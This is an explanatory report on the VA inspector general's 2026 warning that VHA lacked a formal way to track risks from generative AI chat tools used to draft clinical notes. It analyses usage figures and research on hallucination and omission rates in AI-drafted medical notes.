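# The VA inspector general's warning about generative AI chat tools in veterans' health care

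## What the inspector general reported in January 2026

On January 15, 2026, the Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) published a warning about two generative AI chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which clinicians were using in caring for patients and writing medical records. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the part of VA that runs its hospitals and clinics, had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks. The OIG called this a potential risk to patient safety. It reported no cases of patient harm in January or in its full report, published on June 11, 2026.

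The warning itself, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), fills two pages, footnotes included.

### The department, its watchdog and the chat tools

VA is the second-largest employer in the federal government. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), the department employs about 450,000 people, has a $441 billion budget for fiscal year 2026 and serves an estimated 18 million veterans. One branch pays benefits, another maintains national cemeteries, and VHA runs the country's largest integrated health system.

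The OIG is the department's independent watchdog. The Inspector General Act of 1978 lets it examine any VA program, and a 1988 law requires it to monitor the quality of VHA's medical care. It has more than 900 employees and its own line in the VA budget. It cannot order VA to change anything, but it publishes findings, makes recommendations, keeps Congress informed and asks VA every quarter what progress it has made. The January memo came from its Office of Healthcare Inspections, whose staff include physicians, nurses, social workers and pharmacists.

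Generative AI systems produce new content, such as text or images, from patterns in existing data. A user operates a generative AI chat tool by typing instructions, called prompts. For clinical work, the user gives the tool a prompt and patient information, such as a visit transcript, and the tool drafts a note or summary. VA built VA GPT for its staff and provides Microsoft's Copilot Chat to all employees. During the review, neither tool could search the web, so their knowledge was out of date. VHA has since reported that Copilot Chat can search the web, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's full report from June, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

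Two kinds of error matter most for a medical record. A hallucination is content that an AI system presents as fact although it is false or has no basis in the source, such as a record of an examination that nobody carried out. An omission is relevant information in the source that the output leaves out. Military.com's article *VA's AI Tools Lack Patient Safety Oversight, Watchdog Warns* gives the example of a drug allergy missing from a summary. A clinician who reads only that summary cannot tell that the allergy has been left out.

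The OIG issued its warning as a "preliminary result advisory memorandum", a format it had introduced in late 2025. The OIG publishes these memorandums before a review ends, and they contain no formal recommendations. The VA Office of Inspector General's *November 2025 Highlights* (2025) says they are meant to share critical preliminary findings widely so that VHA facilities can address similar weaknesses early. The format replaced brief reports such as one on patients' own insulin pumps. The OIG wrote that report after a patient at a VA hospital in Lexington attempted suicide and staff had not recognized the pump as a danger.

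No such incident prompted the AI memo. Cheryl Mason, the inspector general since August 2025, said in a radio interview, The Federal Drive with Terry Gerton's *VA rolled out new AI tools quickly* (2026), that the OIG had been looking at AI in the department since late 2023. She described the review as ordinary oversight, not a response to a complaint or allegation.

The format also affects how far readers can rely on the memo. In the six months to March 2026 the OIG issued five of these memorandums, which it counts as "other work products", separate from its 88 oversight reports. According to a note at the front of the AI memo, the review followed the professional standards for federal inspections, except the standard for reporting. In other words, the inspectors followed the usual rules for fieldwork but published before they had a full report.

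### The claims and the evidence for them

The two chat tools are the only general-purpose ones that VHA authorizes for use with patient health information, though VA staff also have other AI chat tools. The January memo bases its description of the tools on a draft document, labeled "pre-decisional", from VHA's Digital Health Office on the appropriate use of VA GPT in clinical settings. Clinicians were thus already using the tools with patient data while at least one piece of guidance on proper use was unfinished. The inspectors noted the document's draft status in a footnote and drew no conclusion from it.

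The OIG says staff can use the output to support medical decisions and can copy it into a patient's electronic health record. It does not report how many clinicians do either, or how often, and the memo does not establish whether clinicians use the tools to diagnose patients. Some press coverage was more definite. Nieberg (2026) wrote in *VA watchdog issues warning on AI use by medical staff*, an article for the military news site Task & Purpose, that doctors were not using AI to diagnose patients. Mason was less definite on The Federal Drive with Terry Gerton, saying that clinicians all use the tools differently, which was part of the concern.

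Copying matters because the text may be wrong. The inspectors wrote that generative AI can produce inaccurate output, including omissions, and that these errors may affect diagnosis and treatment. As evidence, they cited a study from outside VA of errors in AI summaries of medical text, which Elham Asgari and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in May 2025. Nieberg identifies the researchers' employers as TORTUS AI, a company with an AI assistant for clinicians, and a National Health Service trust in London. The study makes such errors plausible at any hospital that uses these tools, but it does not show how often VA GPT or Copilot Chat errs when VA clinicians use them.

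In a July 2023 bulletin, two VA offices told staff that generative AI brings new risks and unknown consequences that could significantly damage veterans' privacy and safety. According to U.S. Medicine, a trade publication, the main hazards in that guidance are misinformation, bias and discrimination, and threats to data privacy and security. The department had thus acknowledged the danger in writing two and a half years before the memo, and the OIG's complaint was about what VHA had built, or failed to build, to deal with it.

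Part of that complaint concerns the National Center for Patient Safety, a VHA office whose experts follow trends in errors, alert hospitals and teach staff about hazards. A VHA directive gives the center and the Office of Quality Management operational oversight of VHA's patient safety programs. The OIG determined from interviews that the people who introduced the chat tools for clinical use had not coordinated with the center. They worked at the National AI Institute, a VHA office that had three staff, and on the Chief AI Officer team in VA's central technology office. The institute's acting director and the Chief AI Officer led VHA's AI work through what the January memo calls an informal collaboration.

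The OIG described the directive and what it had heard in interviews, but it did not allege a violation. *VA's AI Tools Lack Patient Safety Oversight, Watchdog Warns* nonetheless treats the lack of coordination as a breach of the directive.

The memo's main finding is that VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. This finding also rests on interviews, with leaders from the National AI Institute, the central technology office and the National Center for Patient Safety. The interviews are fairly good evidence that no formal process existed, because someone in those three offices would almost certainly have known about one, and each office had every reason to mention it to an inspector.

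VHA already had a system for reporting medical errors and near misses, and clinicians could use it to report a faulty note. But VHA had no process designed for AI, with agreed rules on what counts as an AI error and who should be told. In an interview for WMAR-2 News' *As VA expands AI in health care, OIG raises concerns* (2026), Mason said each medical professional was more or less alone in working out how and where to report a problem. The same mistake could therefore recur in several hospitals without anyone connecting the cases. The inspectors called this the loss of a feedback loop, because errors that nobody collects can't be used to improve the tools or the instructions staff give them.

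### How the inspectors worked, and what they did not examine

The memo gives neither the number of interviews nor the names of the people interviewed. The June report adds that the VA Office of Inspector General reviewed VA and federal policies, internal documents, internal communications and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders in VHA and the central technology office. The report does not list front-line clinicians among the people interviewed. The inspection team had four members, with credentials in psychology, social work, law and medicine. For the June report, they used Copilot Chat, one of the two tools under review, to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. They used standardized prompts that had been peer reviewed and evaluated, and they checked the output against the original material. VA's guidance also makes staff responsible for reviewing AI output for accuracy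 before they use it, according to *VA's AI Tools Lack Patient Safety Oversight, Watchdog Warns*. But the inspector general found that VA did not centrally evaluate the prompts that clinicians used with the same tool.

The January memo contains no evidence of how the chat tools affected patients. Policies, minutes and interviews with managers can show how an organization supervises a technology, but they are a poor guide to its effects on patients. The inspectors did not audit patient records by comparing notes that clinicians had drafted with the chat tools to the source material, and they did not measure an error rate at VA. They also described no case in which a wrong or missing detail had affected anyone's care, as Nieberg also noted on the day of publication.

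That absence is not evidence that the tools are safe, because an organization that does not track AI errors will have few to show an inspector, whether or not they occur. Without such records, the memo also does not support the claim that the tools have injured veterans.

In its memo, the OIG told VHA's leaders about the risk and promised a fuller analysis, but it did not ask VA to stop using the tools or take any other specific action. The web page for the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* lists no recommendations. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that this was because the review was still under way.

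### From October to June

The OIG's two publications give the following dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 14, 2025 | The OIG begins its review |
| October 20 to November 12, 2025 | The team stops work because of the government shutdown |
| December 10, 2025 | The team completes its last interview for the memo |
| January 5, 2026 | The OIG sends a draft to VHA |
| January 7, 2026 | Date at the head of the memo |
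| January 15, 2026 | The OIG publishes the memo |
| February 2, 2026 | The team completes its last interview for the full report |
| June 11, 2026 | The OIG publishes the full report |

The VA Office of Inspector General's web summary gives October 16 as the start of the review, two days later than both publications do, but this discrepancy is minor. The team had four working days before the shutdown forced it to stop, then about four weeks between its return and its last interview for the memo. That is a short time for a national review, which helps to explain why the memo covers only questions that a handful of managers could answer.

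Dr. Julie Kroviak, then acting head of the Office of Healthcare Inspections, signed the memo and addressed it to VA's under secretary for health. Copies went to the House and Senate veterans' committees, veterans' organizations and the White House budget office, among others. Mason told The Federal Drive with Terry Gerton that another reason for going public early was to reach clinicians while their leaders were still working out a policy. The full report came 21 weeks after the memo and made three recommendations, on permitted uses, safeguards and monitoring.

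### How people read the warning

VA did not publicly dispute the finding. Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said in a one-sentence statement for Nextgov/FCW's *VHA lacks ‘formal mechanism’ for mitigating clinical AI chatbot risks, watchdog says* (2026) that AI only supports clinicians and that VA staff always make the decisions about care. The VA health system in Maryland gave the same statement to WMAR-2 News, a Baltimore station. The station then asked whether clinicians must independently verify AI text before using it, and how local managers work with the national patient safety offices. VA referred the station back to the statement.

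Matthew Miller, formerly the executive director of VA's suicide prevention program, gave the most alarmed reading of the memo. He told Nieberg that the OIG was recommending a "stopping of the presses" for the two tools. The memo contains no such recommendation, and Mason later ruled it out. When Terry Gerton, the host of The Federal Drive, suggested that the memo was a flashing yellow light rather than a stop sign, Mason agreed and adopted the phrase. Miller's view of the urgency was better supported, since the OIG had called the issue critical and had chosen not to wait for its final report. His summary of the underlying problem, that appropriate safeguards in the process might not be in place, is also close to what the inspectors wrote.

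David Shulkin, who was VA secretary in 2017 and 2018 and now advises health care companies on technology, saw no reason for VA to stop or slow down. He told Nieberg that veterans should have the best technology available and that the memo should not become a reason to steer away from AI. But he also called the memo appropriate and said VA needed to do more to ensure staff use the tools properly. Mason similarly told WMAR-2 News that the aim was to manage the change responsibly without slowing innovation.

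James McCormick, executive director of government affairs at Vietnam Veterans of America, told Nieberg that the group had received no complaints about AI at VA and would support a closer look if problems had come up. This is the only evidence from the patients' side in the early coverage. It is weak because veterans can complain about a chat tool only if they know a clinician used one, and VA could not tell which records its staff had written with AI.

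## How VA clinicians use VA GPT and Copilot Chat

### Two office tools that clinicians could use

VA introduced VA GPT as a tool for office work. In 2024 the office of VA's chief technology officer was piloting two chat interfaces it had built in-house with Microsoft's help. The larger one was a basic chatbot, and the smaller one let staff upload documents and ask questions about them. Kaeli Yuen led the office's work on data and AI products. In *VA staffers are piloting two chatbots for internal use*, Nihill's article for the federal technology news site FedScoop, Yuen said the uses included summarizing documents, writing emails, drafting talking points and preparing performance reviews. Yuen also said the tools had fewer features than the team wanted, but that the team had learned a lot about possible uses from employees who tried them.

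VA GPT launched in 2025 and appears to have grown out of these pilots. The department reported one use of generative AI in 2023 and 27 in 2024, according to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

On September 15, 2025, Charles Worthington, then VA's chief technology officer and chief AI officer, told a House Veterans' Affairs subcommittee that every VA employee now had access to a secure generative AI tool. Representative Morgan Luttrell was skeptical about how far AI had spread, saying several VA sites had told him they had no AI functions because they were not ready, according to FedScoop's *VA leader eyes ‘aggressive deployment’ of AI as watchdog warns of challenges*. VA's AI strategy, *Building the Future* (2025), still listed VA GPT as a pilot that October.

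VA employees got Copilot Chat, the basic version of Microsoft's workplace assistant, in July 2025. The fuller version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, works inside programs such as Word and Excel. VA had not yet offered it to everyone by October, when the VA Library Network described both versions in its training slides, *Intro to genAI and Prompt Engineering* (2025).

VA approved both chat tools for patient information, and both accept files. VA GPT began taking uploads in September 2025, up to 20 PDFs at a time, and Copilot Chat allowed three files a day.

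VA does not name the language model behind VA GPT in its strategy or in the librarians' slides, and neither does the OIG. The tool's name and Microsoft's part in building it suggest but do not confirm that it uses one of OpenAI's GPT models. The model matters because some models make more mistakes than others, and a developer can switch models without renaming the tool. Outside researchers who wanted to test how VA GPT handles a clinical transcript would not know which model to test.

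VA has since begun to describe clinical work as an ordinary use for general-purpose AI. In late May 2026 it asked AI companies for information about a new chat interface for its workforce. One example user in the request was an oncology clinician who looks up drug interactions, summarizes a patient's history and writes take-home materials, according to FedScoop's *VA seeks information on new AI interface and API for workforce*. By then VA held licenses for government or enterprise versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and was piloting tools from several AI companies.

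### Sign-ups, daily users and hours saved

VA's figures for VA GPT users have stayed roughly level since the fall of 2025. Task & Purpose cites nearly 100,000 users in September 2025, and the strategy that was online in October gives more than 100,000. VA's 2025 inventory of its AI systems gives over 95,000, as MeriTalk reported in February 2026. The inventory describes VA GPT as helping with administrative tasks.

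These figures count sign-ups, and far fewer people use the tool on a given day. The request to AI companies again listed 95,000 sign-ups for VA GPT, along with just over 5,500 daily users, FedScoop reported. That is about one in 17 of those signed up, and a little over 1 percent of VA's workforce. Some of the others presumably use VA GPT once a week, tried it once and gave up, or have moved to Copilot Chat, but the public figures do not separate these groups.

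The same coverage gives no separate count of Copilot Chat users. Military Times reported in June 2026 that more than 50,000 VA personnel used commercial AI products, which include Copilot Chat, the writing aid Grammarly, a coding assistant and software that transcribes meetings.

VA's claims about time savings come from its own surveys and an internal study. In the 2025 surveys, VA GPT users reported saving two to three hours a week on average, and about 70 percent said the tool had improved their job satisfaction. VA put the cost at $1.25 per user per month and the time saved at about ten hours per user per month. Leaving aside the cost of any mistakes, the tool would pay for itself even if staff had overestimated the time saved tenfold, which helps to explain why VA wanted everyone to have it.

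Kimberly McManus, the acting Chief AI Officer, gave a higher figure at a conference on September 2, 2026. According to MeriTalk, she said an agency study had found that employees using general-purpose AI tools saved about six hours a week. *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care*, published by the event's host, GovCIO Media & Research, reports that some employees saved up to six hours, which makes six the maximum instead of the typical result. MeriTalk also counts software that transcribes clinical visits among the general-purpose tools, so the study may have measured a different set of tools from the 2025 surveys. The two results therefore do not show that savings from VA GPT doubled or tripled within a year.

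None of these accounts gives the number of participants or separates clinicians from office staff. Users estimated the 2025 savings themselves, and people who had given up on the tool were probably less likely to answer. Clinicians should also spend part of the time a chat tool saves in writing a note on checking it, and VA's figures do not show whether users subtracted that checking time.

### From a visit transcript to a note in the record

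The VA Office of Inspector General calls the method that clinicians use "document-grounded generation" because the model bases its text on a document that the user supplies. When someone asks a chatbot about a drug's side effects, by contrast, the answer comes from what the model learned in training. Training still affects how the model phrases a note and what it tends to include, even when it has a document to work from.

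A clinician pastes text into the chat window or uploads a file and types an instruction. The clinician then reads the draft, corrects it or asks for another version, and copies the result into the patient's record.

In an invented example, a nurse practitioner sees a 68-year-old veteran about his blood pressure. In the transcript, he says he takes 20 milligrams of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, in the mornings but skipped it on three days last week because it makes him dizzy when he stands up. His blood pressure is 152 over 88. The nurse practitioner suggests taking the drug at bedtime, orders a blood test for kidney function and potassium, and asks him to come back in four weeks. She does not listen to his heart or lungs.

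After the visit she pastes the transcript into VA GPT and asks for a concise progress note in the usual four parts: what the patient reported, what the clinician found, the assessment and the plan. The tool returns this draft:

> **Subjective:** 68-year-old man seen for follow-up of high blood pressure. Takes lisinopril 20 mg daily. Reports dizziness on standing.
>
> **Objective:** Blood pressure 152/88. Heart rhythm regular. Lungs clear.
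>
> **Assessment:** High blood pressure, not controlled on current dose.
>
> **Plan:** Take lisinopril at bedtime. Check kidney function and potassium. Return in four weeks.

Most of the draft is accurate, and it reads like a competent note. But the findings about the heart and lungs are a hallucination, since nobody examined either. The draft also omits the three skipped doses, which makes the assessment misleading because the veteran was not taking the current dose consistently. The nurse practitioner deletes the invented examination but does not notice that the skipped doses are missing, and she copies the text into the record and signs it.

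Four weeks later, a colleague sees the same veteran and reads the note. The colleague could reasonably conclude that 20 milligrams is too little and prescribe more, which might worsen the dizziness. If the veteran mentions the skipped doses again, the omission would do no harm. Either way, the colleague would have no reason to suspect that a chat tool had written the first version of the note.

At four points in this example, information about the use of AI disappears:

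| What happens | What VA has no means of recording |
|---|---|
| The nurse practitioner pastes the transcript into VA GPT | That she is using the tool for patient care and not for an email |
| She deletes the invented examination | That the draft contained an error, unless she reports it herself |
| She copies the text into the record and signs it | That VA GPT wrote most of the note |
| Her colleague reads the note | That it began as an AI draft |

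VA can evidently count how many people use VA GPT each day, so it has some record of the tool's use, but nothing links a chat to the patient's record. The OIG found no process for labeling text from a chat tool. A clinician could add a line saying that AI drafted the note, but VA could not rely on such lines to find every AI-drafted record.

### Why web search matters more for some uses

The chat tools could not search the web during the review. That would hardly matter for the invented note, since the transcript contained everything the note needed. It matters more when a clinician asks about something outside the document, such as whether a treatment guideline has changed. According to the VA Library Network, VA GPT's knowledge cutoff was October 2023, so in October 2025 it could have given a two-year-old answer without any sign that it was out of date. It also could not link to a source.

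The librarians told staff about two other tools that did provide links, the AI search engine Perplexity and OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions from medical literature. VA allowed staff to use both but had not approved either, and the librarians warned in their slides that the two terms mean different things. Staff were not permitted to enter patient information into either tool. The tools that could read a patient's record could not look anything up, so a clinician with a question about a particular patient could not use one tool for both.

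The June report does not give the date when Copilot Chat gained web search, and it mentions no similar change to VA GPT. Web search should help with questions about current guidelines because the tool can find recent pages that the clinician can check. It does little to correct a note that leaves out what the patient said, and it could introduce new errors if the tool mixes general information from a website with the facts of a particular visit. The OIG did not report testing the new feature.

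### How the inspectors tried to gauge clinical use

The OIG says there was no way to measure how widely staff used the chat tools for clinical care and documentation. A count of daily users doesn't distinguish a nurse practitioner drafting a note from a manager rewriting a memo, and AI-drafted notes can't be counted in the health record because they carry no label. The inspectors therefore looked for indirect evidence and found it in two places.

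One was an app that two VHA employees had created so that colleagues could share prompts for VA GPT and Copilot Chat. The Chief AI Officer team hosted it on its Microsoft Teams site. The inspectors found 135 prompts there and classified 79 of them, or 59 percent, as clinical. Of the clinical prompts, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 were for summaries and 6 had some other purpose.

This is good evidence that VA staff wrote prompts for clinical notes and thought them useful enough to share. It also shows that use of the chat tools had spread well beyond emails and talking points. But the OIG treats the 135 prompts as a sample of all prompts VA users have written, and the sample wasn't random. Employees who upload prompts are likely to be enthusiasts. They are also more likely to share a prompt that others can reuse, such as a template for a progress note, than a one-time question about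 a spreadsheet. And because VHA employees made the app, it may have attracted more people from health care than from the offices that handle benefits or cemeteries.

These tendencies could inflate the clinical share. The sample could also miss a lot of clinical work, because other clinicians may use the tools every day without sharing anything. Even a perfect collection of prompts would not show how often people used each one, since a single template for a clinical note might produce thousands of notes or none. The 59 percent is therefore a share of the prompts in one app, and it does not measure the share of clinicians who use the tools or of records that contain AI text.

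The inspectors also cited activity on two Teams discussion sites over the 90 days from October 9, 2025, to January 6, 2026. The Chief AI Officer team's site for feedback on VA GPT had 10,997 active users, who wrote 1,303 posts and replies and left 1,933 reactions. The National AI Institute's more general AI site had 4,835 active users, 585 posts and replies, and 1,043 reactions. The OIG treats these numbers as an indicator of the chat tools' popularity and calls the engagement substantial.

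These figures are a weak indicator of clinical use. Most active users on the feedback site must have only read it. Even if every post and reaction came from a different person, more than 7,700 people neither posted nor reacted. Some of them may have come to learn whether they should try VA GPT. The figures also do not separate clinicians from other employees, and they exclude clinicians who use Copilot Chat every day without visiting either site.

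Some press coverage turned this activity into a count of people using the chat tools. The HIPAA Journal's *VA OIG Identifies Lack of Oversight of VA GenAI Chat Tools*, an article in a health privacy trade publication, states that the review found more than 15,000 VA staff members using them. The June report does not include that figure. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) pointed this out in November and inferred that the number came from adding the figures for the two Teams sites. Their sum is 15,832, so the inference is very likely correct.

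Adding the two sites' figures together double-counts anyone who was active on both. The total is also far below the 95,000 people who had signed up for VA GPT alone, so it is a poor estimate of the tools' total audience. As an estimate of clinical users, it could be too high or too low. The HIPAA Journal similarly overgeneralized from the prompts when it listed clinical notes and summaries among the most common uses of the tools. The OIG had found only that they were the most common purposes among the clinical prompts in the sample.

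### Tips instead of rules for writing prompts

The quality of a chat tool's output depends partly on the prompt. In the invented example, the nurse practitioner asked only for a concise note in a standard format. She might have received a better draft if she had told the tool to include every missed dose and leave out any examination not mentioned in the transcript. VA let users decide what to put in their prompts. The Chief AI Officer team and the National AI Institute gave staff tip sheets, presentations and training, including instructions for clinical documentation with VA GPT, but the OIG found that their advice on prompts was "not prescriptive".

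The librarians' training shows how general VA's advice could be. It teaches staff to describe the task, the context and the intended reader, to assign the chatbot a role, and to correct its mistakes. It also suggests telling the chatbot to take information only from government websites. That could work with Perplexity, but neither of the approved tools could open a website at the time. The slides list common tasks from earlier demonstrations, none of them a clinical note: a performance review, a project plan, a search for broken links and a memo to justify a contract.

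The VA Library Network gives more specific advice on checking the output. Its slides advise staff to compare facts with trusted sources, look for missing perspectives and notice where information is incomplete. For a visit note, the trusted source is the transcript or the clinician's memory of the visit. Finding an omission may require rereading the whole transcript, and a clinician who does that for every note loses some of the time the tool was meant to save.

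One of VA's AI leaders acknowledged to the inspectors that the tools "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions". Yet VA hosted an app where clinicians could find 56 prompts for writing notes, and gave them no assurance that anyone had tested the prompts.

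## How errors enter an AI-drafted note and how often

### What goes wrong in a draft

Errors in an AI-drafted note range from obvious to almost invisible, and both kinds can change a patient's care. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collected examples by running 142 consultations that involved no real patients through three commercial ambient scribes, which turn the audio or transcript of a visit into a note. VA's chat tools do a similar job when a clinician pastes in a transcript, so they can make the same kinds of mistake, though not necessarily as often.

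The most striking hallucinations are invented findings. Two of the scribes included physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash. In a visit about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who trusted that note might have withheld it.

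A language model produces text that is likely in its context, and most medical notes list findings under the physical examination heading. Asking for a standard four-part note therefore makes the model more likely to write examination findings, even if no one examined the patient.

Omissions happen because a summary has to leave out most of the conversation, and important details can be cut along with the small talk. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note listed a new prescription with no allergy status. In another, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the advice but not the diagnosis, so a colleague seeing the patient a week later would not know what the first clinician had suspected.

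A reversed negation can be hard to notice because it changes so little of the text. One patient reported inflamed knees, and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note said the patient denied both. A colleague reading it might stop looking for an infected joint. It can be just as hard to notice when a note attributes a condition to the wrong person. One scribe recorded a grandmother's cancer as the mother's, which could make the patient's own risk look higher and lead to unnecessary tests.

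Drafts can also record planned care as already done. In one example, a patient still had to arrange an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) with the receptionist. The note recorded it as done at the clinic that day, so the next clinician would have no reason to order one.

An AI draft sometimes gets the facts right but invents the reason for them. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary of a simulated patient record that wrongly attributed the clinician's increase of a diabetes drug to worsening blood sugar control. The patient had tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done. A reader of the summary might conclude that the drug was failing and add a second one.

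Some of the scribes' mistakes may have started with misheard audio. For example, one note replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug nobody had mentioned. A chat tool that receives a transcript can't mishear audio, but it will repeat any errors in the transcript.

A draft can also agree with everything in the transcript and still be wrong because the tool's information is out of date. It might, for example, add a screening interval that experts have since revised. Studies that compare a note only with its transcript, including the one the OIG relied on, do not count such mistakes.

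### The study behind the OIG's figures

The VA Office of Inspector General took its error rates from a single study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of medical visits and paid doctors to check the notes sentence by sentence. Most or all of the transcripts came from PriMock, a public collection of British primary care consultations between clinicians and actors playing patients. The researchers ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, for a total of 450 notes, and usually changed the prompt or the procedure between experiments. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4 with its randomness setting at zero.

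Fifty doctors reviewed the notes for £5 each, with two doctors checking each note against its transcript. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Where the two reviewers disagreed, a senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience decided.

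All seven authors worked for TORTUS AI, and one was its chief executive. The first prompts they tested came from the company's product, and its senior clinicians made the final decision on what counted as an error. The paper discloses the employment but declares no competing interests. One of its main conclusions, that well-designed prompts make AI notes safe, would benefit the company. Outsiders can check part of the work because the transcripts and prompts are public.

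The two headline rates have different denominators:

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The last row shows the counts divided by the 450 notes. Asgari and colleagues emphasize that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission was. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

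The OIG describes the omission rate as applying to sentences "with relevant clinical information", but the rate was calculated from all the sentences in the transcripts, which would include greetings and small talk. GPT-4 must therefore have left out more than 3.5 percent of the relevant sentences, though the paper does not report how much more. Nieberg reported errors in 1 to 3 percent "of cases", which a reader could take to mean 1 to 3 percent of patients, but the average note in the study had almost four omissions.

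Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications and 56 were negations that contradicted a relevant fact. Another 33 mixed in unrelated topics, and 20 gave a cause that nobody had stated. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that colleagues read to learn what to do next.

The totals also include unusual runs, such as one in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves for comparison and one in which the researchers started with a deliberately bad note to see whether a second pass by the model would repair it. The 1.47 and 3.45 percent figures are averages across a development project, not results from any single way of using GPT-4.

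### How the prompt changed the error rates

The differences between runs are more useful for VA than the averages. Each row below covers 25 notes:

| Run | Instructions to the model | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A template and general appeals for accuracy | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 8 | A standard note format and specific writing rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
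| 5 | List the facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| 6 | Fill in a fixed electronic form | 4 at most | 61 | 130 |
| 11 | Fill in the form, with specific writing rules | 2 | 0 | 54 |

In run 3, the researchers told the model that every decision was a matter of life and death and that it had to be 100 percent accurate. For run 8, they replaced that appeal with concrete rules. The model had to include important negations, state whether the patient had drug allergies, give the dose and frequency of each medicine, and leave out any section the transcript had no information for. The last rule addresses the kind of error in the invented blood pressure visit, where VA GPT added heart and lung findings.

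In run 5, the model extracted the facts before writing the note. Major hallucinations rose to 25, from 4 in run 3, and major omissions nearly doubled. Extracting the facts first sounds like a sensible precaution that a clinician could easily recommend to colleagues, and the researchers might have kept it if no one had checked the notes against the transcripts.

The fall in major hallucinations, from four to one across 25 notes, could easily be chance, although the fall in omissions is less likely to be. The researchers changed several instructions at once between runs 3 and 8, so nobody can tell which helped. They also refined their prompts on a small set of transcripts, so the best prompts may do worse on other visits.

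The OIG concluded that an organized effort to refine and test prompts could reduce VA's errors. The study supports that conclusion better than any particular error rate. Some of the 56 note prompts that VA staff had shared may be as good as the one used in run 8, and others as bad as the one used in run 5.

### From a rate per sentence to a rate per note

A rate of 1.5 percent sounds low, but a note has many sentences. Multiplying the OIG's rounded figures, 1.5 percent by 44 percent, gives a major hallucination in 0.66 percent of note sentences. The chance that a given sentence is free of one is then 99.34 percent. If errors occur independently of each other, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one is

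1 − 0.9934³⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or about 18 percent. Thirty sentences is close to the study's average of 29, and the unrounded counts give almost the same answer.

The same calculation gives a worse result for omissions. Major omissions were 0.58 percent of transcript sentences, and the average transcript had 110 sentences. On the same assumption, about 47 percent of notes would lack at least one detail that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

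Errors in a note probably do not occur independently. A model that identifies the wrong knee as the painful one may repeat the mistake in the history, the examination and the plan. A confusing visit also creates more chances for error than a simple one. For the same average number of errors per note, clustering means that fewer notes contain errors, but those notes contain more of them.

The audit by Fox and colleagues suggests that errors cluster in some notes, but only modestly. They estimated that the errors they had confirmed included about 265 distinct ones in 565 notes. If those had been distributed at random, about 37 percent of notes would have had at least one, but 31 percent did.

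The prompt matters more than clustering. Run 5 produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. At that rate, again assuming independence, about 63 percent of notes would contain at least one. At run 8's rate, 4 percent would, so the 18 percent figure doesn't describe either run.

Asgari and colleagues did not measure VA's error rate. The undisclosed model behind VA GPT may be better or worse than GPT-4 was in 2023. A visit with a British actor who has one or two complaints is also easier to summarize than a visit with a veteran who has six chronic conditions and a long list of drugs. VA clinicians also use the chat tools to summarize existing records, which the study did not test. To find its own rate, VA would have to compare a sample of its AI-drafted notes with their sources.

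### What newer studies found

The studies published since then disagree on the error rate, partly because they count different things. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who test AI summaries of medical text, reports that hallucination rates in the literature range from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. The lowest figure comes from Asgari and colleagues. The OIG thus used a rate from the low end of the range, which makes it hard to accuse the inspectors of exaggerating.

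Fox and colleagues measured how much the error rate depends on the standard of review. They had AI models propose possible errors in their 565 notes, then had other AI reviewers try to refute each one. Counting only the errors that survived this strict review, 31 percent of notes contained at least one. For the one product that received written transcripts, as a VA chat tool would, the share was 21 percent. The researchers then took 115 of the notes and told an AI reviewer to keep any error that a reasonable person would want corrected before the note entered the record. With the same notes and the same reviewing model, the share with an error rose from 28 to 97 percent. Two clinicians who checked samples agreed with nearly all the confirmed errors. They also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine, so the strict count is probably too low.

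Omissions remain a problem with recent models. Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, tested ten models on fictional patients whose records cover several visits. Because the researchers built the patients from medical teaching material, they knew which findings a reader should draw from each record. Even the best model missed roughly half of the clinically relevant findings when it summarized a record, though a busy doctor might also leave out some of them. On the related task of listing a patient's diagnoses, the best model matched the average of seven physicians but fell well short of the best physician.

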